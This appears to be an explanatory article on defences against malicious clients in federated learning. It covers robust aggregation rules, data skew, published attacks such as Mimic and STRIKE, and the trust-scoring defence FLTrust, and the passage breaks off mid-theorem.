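# Federated learning defences that do not rely on an honest majority, and how they fare on skewed data

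## What do federated learning defences assume about the majority, and what is skew?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. These parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server then combines the clients' changes. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some early uses: next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit-risk prediction at WeBank, and drug discovery in MELLODDY, a joint project of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

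A server that never sees the training data cannot check whether a client computed its change honestly. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Most defences against such clients compare the changes with one another and follow the majority. They assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. They also assume, less obviously, that honest clients send roughly similar changes.

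### One round of training

Let w be the model's parameters, a list that may contain billions of numbers. The server begins a round by sending w to some or all of the clients. Client i starts from w, runs some steps of gradient descent on its own data to get slightly different parameters wᵢ, and sends back the difference gᵢ = wᵢ − w, called the client update. (Some papers call it a gradient and reverse its sign, which makes no substantive difference.) The server then applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the client updates into one change g, and adds g to w, usually after multiplying it by a step size. The next round starts from the new w.

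When nobody expects an attack, the usual aggregation rule is federated averaging (FedAvg), which Google developed. It averages the client updates, weighting each in proportion to the client's number of training examples.

A single dishonest client can ruin the average. Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients with datasets of equal size. Nine honest clients each send 1. If the tenth sends −59, the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5, and the model moves five units in the wrong direction. To make the average equal any number U, the attacker sends 10U − 9. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one attacker has the same control over every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, in any number of dimensions. Exact control requires the attacker to know what the others send, which the proof assumes, but an attacker without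 that knowledge can still do plenty of damage by sending a large number.

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a backdoor attack causes errors only on inputs that the attacker chooses, such as images with a particular logo. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, point out that backdoors are hard to detect because performance on clean inputs hardly changes. Averaging dilutes a backdoor that only a few clients plant, so the attack that Cao and colleagues describe also enlarges the malicious updates.

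### Krum, trimmed mean and median

Blanchard and colleagues found that two colluding clients can defeat one obvious fix, which is to pick the update closest to all the others. One client sends an update so remote that it pulls the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other sends an update at that centre, where the sum of squared distances is lowest. The server could resist this attack by searching for the tightest group of n − f updates, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of Byzantine clients it wants to tolerate, but the number of groups to search grows exponentially.

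Krum, their compromise, scores each update by summing its squared distances to only the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, so that remote ones don't count. It returns the update with the lowest score. Their proof requires 2f + 2 < n.

The trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean sorts the n client values for a parameter, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest, where k must be at least f. The median takes the middle value. Yin and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), showed that the trimmed mean attains the best possible order of statistical error and that the median comes close under weaker assumptions. They assumed that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

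In a small example, seven clients take part and two of them are Byzantine. The five honest clients send 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so a perfect rule would return their average, 5. In the first attack, the Byzantine clients send 50 and 60. In the second, they both send 9, the same value as one of the honest clients.

| Rule | Attackers send 50 and 60 | Attackers send 9 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 19.3 | 6.1 |
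| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 2) | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Krum (f = 2) | 4 | 9 |

The trimmed mean discards the two lowest values, 2 and 3, and the two highest, then averages 4, 7 and 9. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours, three in this example, and returns the update with the lowest total. Under the first attack that update is 4, whose neighbours 3, 2 and 7 are at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, for a total of 14. Under the second attack each 9 has two other 9s at distance zero and the 7 at a squared distance of 4, so its total is only 4 and Krum returns 9.

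All three rules cope with the crude attack, which ruins the plain average. The plain average happens to land closest to 5 under the discreet attack, and Krum does worst, although Krum returns a value that an honest client sent.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all fail when most clients are dishonest. If three honest clients send 2, 3 and 4 and four attackers send 50, the median is 50. The trimmed mean can discard at most three values from each end, which leaves a single 50. Krum's formula also gives 50.

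### What a robust rule guarantees

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put the aim of such rules into one definition, (f, κ)-robustness, which Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe as the currently accepted notion. Let f be smaller than n/2. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and for any group S of n − f of them,

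‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the group. The left side is the squared error of the rule if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the variance of that group, that is, how much its members disagree. Since the server does not know which clients are honest, the inequality has to hold for every group of that size. A smaller κ means a better rule.

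The definition requires the output to stay near the honest clients' average, whatever the Byzantine clients send. The permitted error grows with the distance between the honest clients' updates, so if those updates are all identical, the rule must return exactly that update. The rule does not have to identify the Byzantine clients or exclude their updates.

In the example above, the honest updates have a variance of 6.8. Allouah and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean that κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is about 6.7 for seven clients and two attackers. Multiplying κ by the variance bounds the squared error at about 45, which is a distance of 6.7 from the true average. The actual distance was 1.7. These bounds cover the worst case and are often far from the actual error on a given set of updates.

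The rules differ in how κ behaves when attackers are rare. With 100 clients of which 10 are Byzantine, the formulas of Allouah and colleagues give about 0.8 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the median and 6.8 for Krum. As the share of attackers shrinks towards zero, so does the coefficient of the trimmed mean. For the median and Krum it does not: the same paper proves that theirs can never fall below one third as long as there is a single Byzantine client. Bareilles and colleagues have since lowered the constant in Krum's bound from 6 to about 5.8 and shown that some analyses that had passed for tight were loose, which does not alter the picture much. (Both bounds are for a slightly changed Krum that ignores f far-off updates where the original ignores f + 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), studied such a change,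 which raises the tolerance from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2.)

The error in a single round carries over to the finished model. G² denotes a bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean of all honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches a point where the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as training goes on. At a perfect stopping point, this squared length would be zero. The 4κG² term remains however long training lasts. No other rule could remove the error entirely, because every algorithm has a minimum error of the order of (f/n)·G².

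The definition has two limits. First, it concerns distance from the honest average, which is relevant to overall accuracy and therefore to untargeted attacks, but a backdoor may need only a displacement small enough to fit within the permitted error. Second, because the inequality holds for every group of n − f updates, the group with the smallest variance constrains the output most. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interpret this as built-in trust in densely packed updates. That trust is misplaced if the densest honest group lies away from the honest average, which they call gradient skew.

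### Why the limit is one half

A server that looks only at the updates cannot always tell which clients are honest. Suppose it receives ten updates, four near a point A and six near a distant point B. The six clients at B may be honest and the other four attackers, or the four at A may be honest and the other six attackers who have agreed to send updates near B. The server receives the same list in both cases, so a rule that uses only the updates gives the same answer in both. An answer near one point is wrong if the clients at the other are honest, and an answer halfway between is wrong in both cases. Choosing at random does not help, because the odds are the same in both cases. Watching the clients for many rounds does not help in principle either, because an attacker can train normally on invented data.

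The honest-majority assumption settles the matter by ruling out the case with six attackers. Nothing in the updates themselves supports that decision.

Allouah and colleagues turn the argument into a short proof. Let n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. The honest group could be the n − f clients that sent 0. Their values have no variance, so an (f, κ)-robust rule must return exactly 0. If f is at least n/2, the honest group could also be n − f clients that all sent 1, so the rule must also return exactly 1. It cannot return both, so n must exceed 2f.

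The same set of updates gives a lower bound on κ when attackers are in the minority. The second group now contains n − 2f zeros, so its average is f/(n − f). The rule must still return 0, so its error is also f/(n − f). Dividing the squared error by the group's variance gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). For 100 clients, the lower bound is 0.125 with 10 attackers, 2 with 40, and 24.5 with 49. The guarantee therefore weakens well before attackers make up half the clients, and with 49 attackers it is close to worthless unless honest clients send nearly identical updates.

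A defence meant to work when more than half of the clients are malicious needs information besides the clients' updates, such as a small clean dataset that the server holds (a root dataset).

An honest majority is not enough to guarantee an exact result. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) studied deterministic algorithms that try to find the model the honest clients would have found without the faulty ones. With n clients, of which up to f are faulty, these algorithms can succeed exactly only if the clients' data are redundant. This means that in any group of n − f clients, every subgroup of at least n − 2f has the same best model as the whole group. If the best models differ by up to ε, no such algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, but an error of 2ε is achievable. Redundancy holds when all clients' data follow one distribution,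 but Liu, Gupta and Vaidya remark that this is rare in practice.

### Data skew and how researchers simulate it

Data skew, or non-IID data ("not independent and identically distributed"), means that the clients' datasets follow different distributions. One client may hold mostly images of cats and another mostly images of lorries. Two clients may hold the same classes in different styles, such as the same digits in different handwriting. Clients can also hold different amounts of data.

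Some datasets come with such differences. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, assigns each writer's characters to one client. But *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the popular benchmarks were not made for federated learning. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) are single collections with ten balanced classes, so experimenters have to divide them among simulated clients. This division determines how similar the honest updates will be. An early scheme sorted the examples by class and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two classes. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, thought this somewhat unrealistic and proposed a scheme that lets experimenters adjust the degree of skew.

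In these experiments, the concentration parameter α of a Dirichlet distribution controls the skew, with smaller values producing more of it. Each draw from this probability distribution is a list of shares that add up to one. The experimenter draws one list per client and uses it to set the share of each class, such as aeroplanes or frogs, in that client's dataset. With a very large α, every client receives the same mixture. As α approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class chosen at random.

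Papers label values of α inconsistently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe skew, while Allouah and colleagues call 0.1 extreme, 1 moderate and 10 low. The formula also varies. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by class shares that add up to one, so with ten classes each class receives a parameter of α/10, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* gives every class the full α. With ten classes, an α of 1 in Hsu and colleagues' formula therefore describes the same skew as an α of 0.1 in *Rethinking LoRA*.

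The other common scheme uses a group probability, q. With ten classes, the experimenter randomly divides the clients into ten groups, one for each class. Each example has probability q of going to its own class's group and probability (1 − q)/9 of going to each of the other groups. The clients in a group share its examples evenly. At q = 0.1, every group is equally likely to receive any example, so there is no skew. Each client holds only one class when q = 1. Cao and colleagues name two of their test sets MNIST-0.1 and MNIST-0.5, after the value of q. In MNIST-0.5, about half of a client's images show its group's digit, and the other nine digits make up the rest in roughly equal parts.

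So a larger q means more skew, while a larger Dirichlet parameter means less. The two schemes also produce different populations of clients. Under the Dirichlet scheme, each client has its own mixture, and some are much more lopsided than others. Under the group scheme, all clients in a group have the same mixture, apart from chance variation, so their honest updates should tend to form ten clusters of similar size. A defence that does well on one population may not do well on the other.

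α and q describe the data. The quantity in the theorems is G², the disagreement among the honest gradients themselves, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use the same measure under the name ζ². Part of the disagreement between updates is mere sampling noise, which falls when clients compute on larger batches of examples. Skew is different, as Karimireddy and colleagues stress, because a client that holds only cats will send a cat-shaped update however many cats it looks at.

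Skew lowers accuracy even without attackers. Hsu and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, five of which took part in each round. Under the strongest skew, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35%, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled data. When the server also used a memory of past updates (momentum), the federated model stayed above 75% at every level of skew, so part of the loss came from the training method rather than the data itself.

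### Too many attackers, or too little agreement

A defence that relies on an honest majority can fail when Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones. The server then needs outside information to identify the honest clients, because it cannot do so from the updates alone, even if all the honest clients send identical updates.

A majority-based defence can also fail with very few attackers, or none, because honest clients disagree. Suppose, adapting an example from Allouah and colleagues, that 50 honest clients send −1 and 50 send +1, so the honest average is 0. If a single attacker also sends +1, the median and Krum both return +1, which disregards half of the honest clients. The damage depends on the rule, since the trimmed mean with k = 1 gives about 0.01, but an honest majority of 100 to 1 did not protect the median or Krum.

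Karimireddy and colleagues saw the effect in real training without attackers. They split a version of MNIST, in which some digits were much rarer than others, among 20 honest clients. When the clients' data followed the same distribution, Krum and the median both reached about 98% accuracy. With skewed data, Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, while the plain average stayed at 98.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to the robust rules treating unusual updates from clients with rare digits as attacks, so that the models learned only the two or three most common digits.

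## How can a minority of attackers exploit skewed data?

When data are skewed, a robust rule can neglect some honest clients even without an attack, as Krum and the median did on MNIST. An attacker who controls only a minority of clients can worsen this neglect by sending normal-looking updates that add weight to a group of honest clients the rule already favours.

### Copying an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues' Mimic is the simplest attack of this kind. All Byzantine clients pick one honest client and copy its update in every round, as the lone attacker who sent +1 did in the earlier example. A server cannot tell the copies from honest work, because an honest client computed the original. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since the copies need not be exact.

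In a single round the copies shift the result only a little, but the attackers copy the same client every round. The shifts add up in the same direction, so the model learns that client's data at the expense of everyone else's.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested Mimic on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. For the skewed version, they sorted the images by digit and divided them in order among the 20 honest clients, so each held about half of the images of one digit. The five Byzantine clients all copied one honest client, so that client's digit accounted for seven of the 25 updates and every other digit for two.

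Besides Krum and the median, they tested the geometric median and centred clipping. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, moves any update that lies more than a set radius from that guess back to that radius, and averages the results. The table gives test accuracy in per cent under Mimic. Its last column shows the accuracy with bucketing, a repair that the next part explains.

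| Rule | Similar data | Skewed data | Skewed data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Mimic, an attack that copies one client's update, has almost no effect when clients have similar data, because extra copies of a typical update are harmless. On skewed data, it hurts the robust rules more than the plain average, where the copied client's weight cannot exceed 6/25.

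Centred clipping holds up for a similar reason. It drops no update entirely, so a client with unusual data still influences the result, though only to a limited extent. Its weakness is that the clipping radius is hard to set. The right value depends on how much the honest updates differ, which the server does not know and which changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple formula that worked in their experiments and left choosing the radius automatically as an open problem.

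### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Krum is designed to pick a representative client, but none exists if every client holds examples of a different digit. Two fixes therefore average some of the updates first, then apply the robust rule to the averages.

Bucketing, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, shuffles the updates at random, divides them into buckets of s updates, and averages each bucket. The averages differ less than the original updates, with the expected squared distance between two attacker-free buckets s times smaller. But one attacker spoils a whole bucket. If five of 25 clients are attackers, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to five contain an attacker, so the contaminated share can rise from 20% to 38%. Buckets of three would give nine averages, and five attackers could then spoil a majority of them. So s has to stay small, and Karimireddy and colleagues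 found that s = 2 was usually enough. Even so, buckets of two halve the share of attackers that the median is guaranteed to tolerate, from just under a half to just under a quarter.

Bucketing improved all four robust rules under Mimic, though the model trained with Krum still misclassified almost half of the test images. Bucketing also helped when there was no attacker, raising the median rule's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% on the version of MNIST with rare digits.

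Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on random shuffles. It reduces disagreement on average, but an attacker can exploit the bad shuffles, and no (f, κ) guarantee covers the worst case. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n averages. With 17 clients and four attackers, each average covers 13 updates, at least nine of them honest. The server also replaces each attacker's update with such an average, so an update far from the others loses most of its influence.

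They prove that if a rule is (f, κ)-robust, the same rule after NNM is (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This bound goes to zero as the share of attackers does, unlike the bounds for Krum or the median alone. For one attacker among 100 clients, NNM lowers the median's bound from 4.1 to 0.4. However, NNM improves only the order of the bound, and the constant 8 is large. With ten attackers among 100, the formula gives 5.4, slightly worse than the median's 5.1 without NNM. The trimmed mean already has the best possible order, so the theory doesn't guarantee any improvement from adding NNM, but NNM improved it a good deal in experiments. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain why.

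Their main test used MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They ran four attacks besides Mimic. "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) shifts the honest average by a small multiple of the honest clients' spread, and inner product manipulation (IPM) sends the honest average with its sign reversed. In sign flipping, each attacker reverses the sign of its own update, and in label flipping, it trains on wrong labels. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table compares accuracy under Mimic with accuracy under the most damaging of the five attacks.

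| Rule | Mimic: alone / bucketing / NNM | Worst attack: alone / bucketing / NNM |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 86.8 / 94.9 / 97.7 | 10.2 / 36.1 / 70.1 |
| Median | 64.0 / 94.4 / 97.4 | 19.5 / 42.8 / 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.8 / 94.4 / 96.0 | 27.5 / 42.8 / 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 96.9 / 97.7 / 97.2 | 57.9 / 39.8 / 75.3 |

NNM and bucketing both largely neutralise Mimic, but they differ against the other attacks. On MNIST, accuracy with NNM never fell below 70%, whereas with bucketing there was always at least one attack that cut it to 43% or lower. Under ALIE, bucketing reduced the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 39.8%. These MNIST figures are the best accuracy reached during training, so they slightly overstate every method's performance. On CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and only two attackers among 17 clients, ALIE held the bucketed median and geometric median near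 10%, which is no better than guessing.

Neither repair can remove the minimum error that skew imposes on every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues avoided this limit for models large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. In such models, the honest clients' gradients all shrink towards zero near the solution, leaving attackers less and less disagreement to exploit. Their theorem requires the honest clients' disagreement to stay below 1/(60cδ) times the squared length of their average gradient, where δ is the share of attackers and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With 20% attackers and c = 1, that factor is one twelfth, which allows little skew, at least as measured by the honest clients' updates.

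### When the densest group is off-centre

The theorems above account for how widely the honest updates are spread, but not for the shape of their distribution. A symmetrical distribution can have the same variance as one with most updates crowded on one side of the average. Liu and colleagues found honest updates crowded in this way, a pattern called gradient skew.

They split CIFAR-10 among 100 honest clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, trained with FedAvg for 200 rounds, and mapped the updates from six randomly chosen rounds. In each map, a dense group of updates lies to one side of the honest average. Maps for FEMNIST and for ImageNet-12, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, show a similar pattern. The maps are suggestive, but distances on them can mislead. The mapping method, locally linear embedding, preserves which updates are neighbours but distorts other distances,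 so the true average of the updates may not appear at the average position on the map, as the authors point out.

A one-dimensional example shows why such a group matters. Eight honest clients send 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1, 4, 5 and 6. Their average is 2.5, but five of the eight values are close to 1, perhaps because those clients hold similar data and the other three hold something rarer. A server that expects two attackers uses a trimmed mean, which removes two values from each end and averages the remaining 1, 1, 1.1 and 4 to get 1.775. Even with no attacker present, the result is 0.725 below the honest average because the rule removed 5 and 6 as extreme values.

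Now two attackers join and both send 0.8, just beyond the cluster on the side away from the average. The trimmed mean removes both of their values, together with 5 and 6, and keeps 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 and 4, whose average is 1.5. The attack still affects the result because the two low-end deletions now go to the attackers' values, which leaves more of the cluster in place. The total error is 1, of which the attack causes only 0.275.

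Other rules divide the blame differently:

| Rule | Result without attack | Result with attack | Error without attack | Error added by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.5 | 2.16 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.775 | 1.5 | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Krum | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| NNM, then trimmed mean | 1.88 | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Under this attack, the plain average lands closer to 2.5 than any of the defences do, though it would do far worse against an attacker who sends −1,000. The attack adds almost no error to the median, but that is because the median had already ignored the three outlying clients before the attack.

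NNM gives only slight relief. After the attack, it replaces each of the seven low updates with 1.325, the average of the whole low group and one outlier. It replaces each of the three high updates with 2.5, which happens to be exactly right. But the trimmed mean then removes two of these three because they are now the highest values on the list.

### The STRIKE attack

Liu and colleagues designed STRIKE, an attack that exploits this weakness. It places the harmful updates inside the dense, off-centre group of honest ones, on the side farther from the honest average and about as close to the group's members as those members are to one another. A rule that favours dense groups then accepts the harmful updates and treats the honest outliers as the attackers.

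STRIKE matches the size of its group to the number of honest updates the server expects. Suppose ten of 50 clients are Byzantine, so the server expects 40 honest updates. STRIKE selects the 30 honest updates that lie farthest towards the dense side and adds its own ten to make 40. This leaves out ten honest clients, the same as the number of attackers the server expects. They may also be the clients with the rarest data, whose loss hurts the model most.

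The main experiments used CIFAR-10, ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST, with attackers making up 20% of clients. The researchers split each class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-12 among 50 clients using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and kept FEMNIST's natural division. They compared STRIKE with six other attacks: sign flipping, ALIE, IPM, Mimic, MinMax and MinSum. The last two move malicious updates as far from the honest average as possible while staying within the honest clients' spread.

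Each attack was tested against seven aggregation rules, including the median, the geometric median and centred clipping, which were mentioned earlier. Of the other four, Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores, Aksel averages the updates near the median, and RBTM is related to the trimmed mean. DnC removes the updates that stand out most along the direction in which the updates vary most. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of the six other attacks, followed by the accuracy under STRIKE.

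| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6 → 42.9 | 52.7 → 27.2 | 62.1 → 22.1 |
| Median | 49.2 → 48.3 | 51.4 → 43.0 | 58.4 → 55.2 |
| Geometric median | 53.6 → 52.9 | 59.7 → 43.3 | 66.2 → 39.4 |
| Aksel | 46.7 → 38.3 | 54.1 → 38.1 | 34.2 → 16.6 |
| Centred clipping | 51.0 → 50.7 | 11.4 → 8.3 | 72.1 → 18.9 |
| DnC | 60.8 → 59.2 | 59.8 → 53.4 | 75.4 → 17.6 |
| RBTM | 46.8 → 44.8 | 55.3 → 38.8 | 53.4 → 39.3 |

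STRIKE does the most damage in all 21 cases, but its margin over the other attacks varies widely. The margin is largest for DnC on FEMNIST, where accuracy drops to 17.56%, compared with 75.40% under the strongest rival attack. DnC had been about the strongest of the seven rules against the older attacks. On CIFAR-10, DnC's accuracy falls only from 60.81% to 59.16%. For five of the seven rules on CIFAR-10, STRIKE's lead over the strongest rival is under two percentage points, about as much as results varied between repeated runs.

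Liu and colleagues suggest that the updates are more skewed on ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10. That may well be right, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Each dataset had its own type of network. Training on FEMNIST ran for 800 rounds with ten clients sampled in each, while training on the other two ran for 200 rounds with all 50 clients.

STRIKE also remained effective against both repairs, bucketing and NNM. With bucketing on ImageNet-12, it was still the most damaging attack against Multi-Krum, the geometric median and Aksel, while MinSum came close to it against DnC, the median and RBTM. NNM fared worse when the researchers tested it with three rules on ImageNet-12, comparing STRIKE with the three strongest rival attacks. The accuracy of DnC with NNM fell to 38.91% under STRIKE, against 53.68% under sign flipping, the next most damaging attack. The median with NNM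 fell to 39.61% and the geometric median to 40.38%, while no rival attack pushed either below 57%.

Under Mimic, adding NNM raised the median's score from 59.4% to 66.2% and the geometric median's from 60.5% to 67.4%. Oddly, under STRIKE it lowered the scores of all three rules, and DnC lost more than 14 points. The likely reason is how NNM chooses which updates to average. With 50 clients and ten attackers, it replaces each update with the average of its 40 nearest, itself included. For a member of the dense group, those 40 can be the group's 30 honest members and the ten attackers. NNM then spreads the attackers' contribution evenly over most of the updates, which leaves no outliers for DnC to detect.

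### How much of the damage is due to the attack?

Liu and colleagues do not report each rule's accuracy without attackers, so their results cannot be split into the error that the rule makes anyway and the error that the attack adds, as the one-dimensional example can. Accuracy under the mildest rival attack is a rough substitute, because accuracy without any attack is probably at least as high.

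On FEMNIST, DnC keeps 83.6% accuracy under the mildest rival attack. Under STRIKE it loses another 66 points, so STRIKE must cause nearly all of that collapse. The median reaches at most 74.0% under any rival attack, while the other six rules all reach between 81% and 85% under their mildest. The gap is probably accuracy that the median loses on such skewed data even without an attack. Under STRIKE, however, the median keeps 55.2%, the highest of the seven rules. This fits the small example, in which the median's error was already large and the attack added little.

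STRIKE should get little of the credit for centred clipping's poor result on ImageNet-12. The 8.3% accuracy in the table is what guessing among twelve classes would give, but accuracy was no higher than 21% under any other attack, and sign flipping, a crude attack, held it to 14.9%. Something was probably wrong even without STRIKE. An obvious possible cause is the clipping radius, since the experiments used one fixed value for all three datasets.

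The comparison also somewhat favours STRIKE. The researchers ran it at eight strengths and reported the one that gave the lowest test accuracy, but ran ALIE and IPM at only one setting each. At its default strength, STRIKE still beat almost all the rivals in most of the ImageNet-12 tests, so the choice of strength could explain some of the small gaps but not the large ones. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* found that ALIE and IPM become much stronger when adjusted to the wider spread of updates on skewed data, and then often do more damage than MinMax and MinSum. Such adjustments might have narrowed STRIKE's lead.

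### What STRIKE needs in order to work

The attacker in these experiments sees every honest client's update in every round before sending its own. It does not need to know the server's aggregation rule, which makes STRIKE more practical in that respect than attacks tailored to one defence. But a client in an ordinary federated system sees only the shared model and its own data. *Stress-Testing* gives the need for this extra access as a reason why attacks designed for skewed data are often impractical. It also mentions the computation they require, which is less of an obstacle for STRIKE: on ImageNet-12 the attack took about 12 seconds, roughly as long as an honest client's training. Mimic needs only the update of the one client it copies.

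STRIKE also has to find the dense group, which it does using a rule of thumb. In many lopsided distributions, the median and the most common value lie on the same side of the mean, so the attack searches from the mean towards the median. The rule can fail. For the numbers 0, 1, 2, 5 and 5, the mean is 2.6, the median is 2 and the most common value is 5, so the search would start in the wrong direction. Updates with millions of parameters and several clusters leave more room for such mistakes. The rule worked well enough on the datasets tested, particularly ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST, but there is no proof that it will work on others.

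The third requirement is skewed data. Liu and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter from 0.1 to 0.9 on ImageNet-12, with DnC as the defence, and added a case in which all clients' data followed one distribution. STRIKE's lead over rival attacks shrank as the clients' data became more alike, although it remained competitive even in the single-distribution case. Liu and colleagues conclude that any method that makes clients' data or updates more similar may weaken the attack.

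Both the preprint and the conference version of their paper state that, in that experiment, accuracy generally increased under all attacks as the parameter decreased. A smaller parameter means more skew, so accuracy would have to rise with skew, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues and most others have found. A writing error ("increases" for "decreases") seems more likely than a real effect, so the plotted accuracies are more reliable than the sentence. The finding about the shrinking lead concerns the difference between attacks and does not depend on which word is correct.

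In further tests on ImageNet-12, again against DnC, STRIKE did more damage than older attacks when the attackers' share varied from 10% (five of 50 clients) to 40% and when the number of clients varied from 10 to 90.

All seven rules, with or without bucketing or NNM, use only the clients' own updates. Liu and colleagues did not test a reference-based defence, in which the server checks updates against something it trusts, such as a root dataset.

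## Can a small trusted dataset on the server take the majority's place?

A server that holds a few examples known to be clean can compute its own update and use its direction as a trusted reference for the clients' updates, even if most clients are malicious. FLTrust, the defence that Cao and colleagues built on this idea, does not require knowing the number of attackers. Many later reference-based defences modify FLTrust or are compared with it.

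### How FLTrust scores an update

The server first collects a root dataset, by default only 100 labelled examples. In each round, while the clients train on their own data, the server trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset in the same way. This produces the server update, g₀.

When the client updates g₁, …, gₙ arrive, the server compares the direction of each with the direction of g₀. It uses the cosine of the angle between them,

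cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖g₀‖),

which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The client's trust score is this cosine with negative values replaced by zero:

sᵢ = max(0, cᵢ).

The server then stretches or shrinks every client update to the length of its own,

ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ,

so that an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge update. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score:

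g = (s₁ḡ₁ + … + sₙḡₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ).

The server update itself does not enter the average. It only determines the weights and the common length.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the server update is (1, 0), and there are three clients. The first is honest and has data similar to the root dataset. The second is also honest, but it has data from classes missing from the root dataset, and its update is at right angles to the server's. The third is an attacker.

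| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, familiar classes | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest, missing classes | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Attacker | (6, −8) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 · (0.6, −0.8) = (1, 0). Dividing by the total score, 1.4, gives (0.714, 0).

FLTrust's result is much better than the plain average of the three updates, (2.27, −2.13), which the attacker dominates. But the average of the two honest updates is (0.4, 0.8), so FLTrust has lost the second direction entirely. Even without an attacker, it would lose part of that direction, because it would ignore the second client and return (0.8, 0.6). The attacker scores higher than an honest client and cancels what remains in that direction.

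The number of attackers still matters in the second direction. If three attackers send (6, −8), the result is (0.66, −0.37), and the model moves away from what it would learn from the second client's data. The first coordinate stays positive however many attackers there are, because every update with a positive score has a positive component along the server's update. FLTrust therefore removes the need for an honest majority only in the directions that the root dataset covers. In other directions, the outcome depends on the combined weight of the clients on each side.

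### What the theorem proves

Cao and colleagues give FLTrust a theorem that holds "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". Let w* be the best model and wᵗ the model after t rounds. For clients that take one training step per round, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ · ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ.

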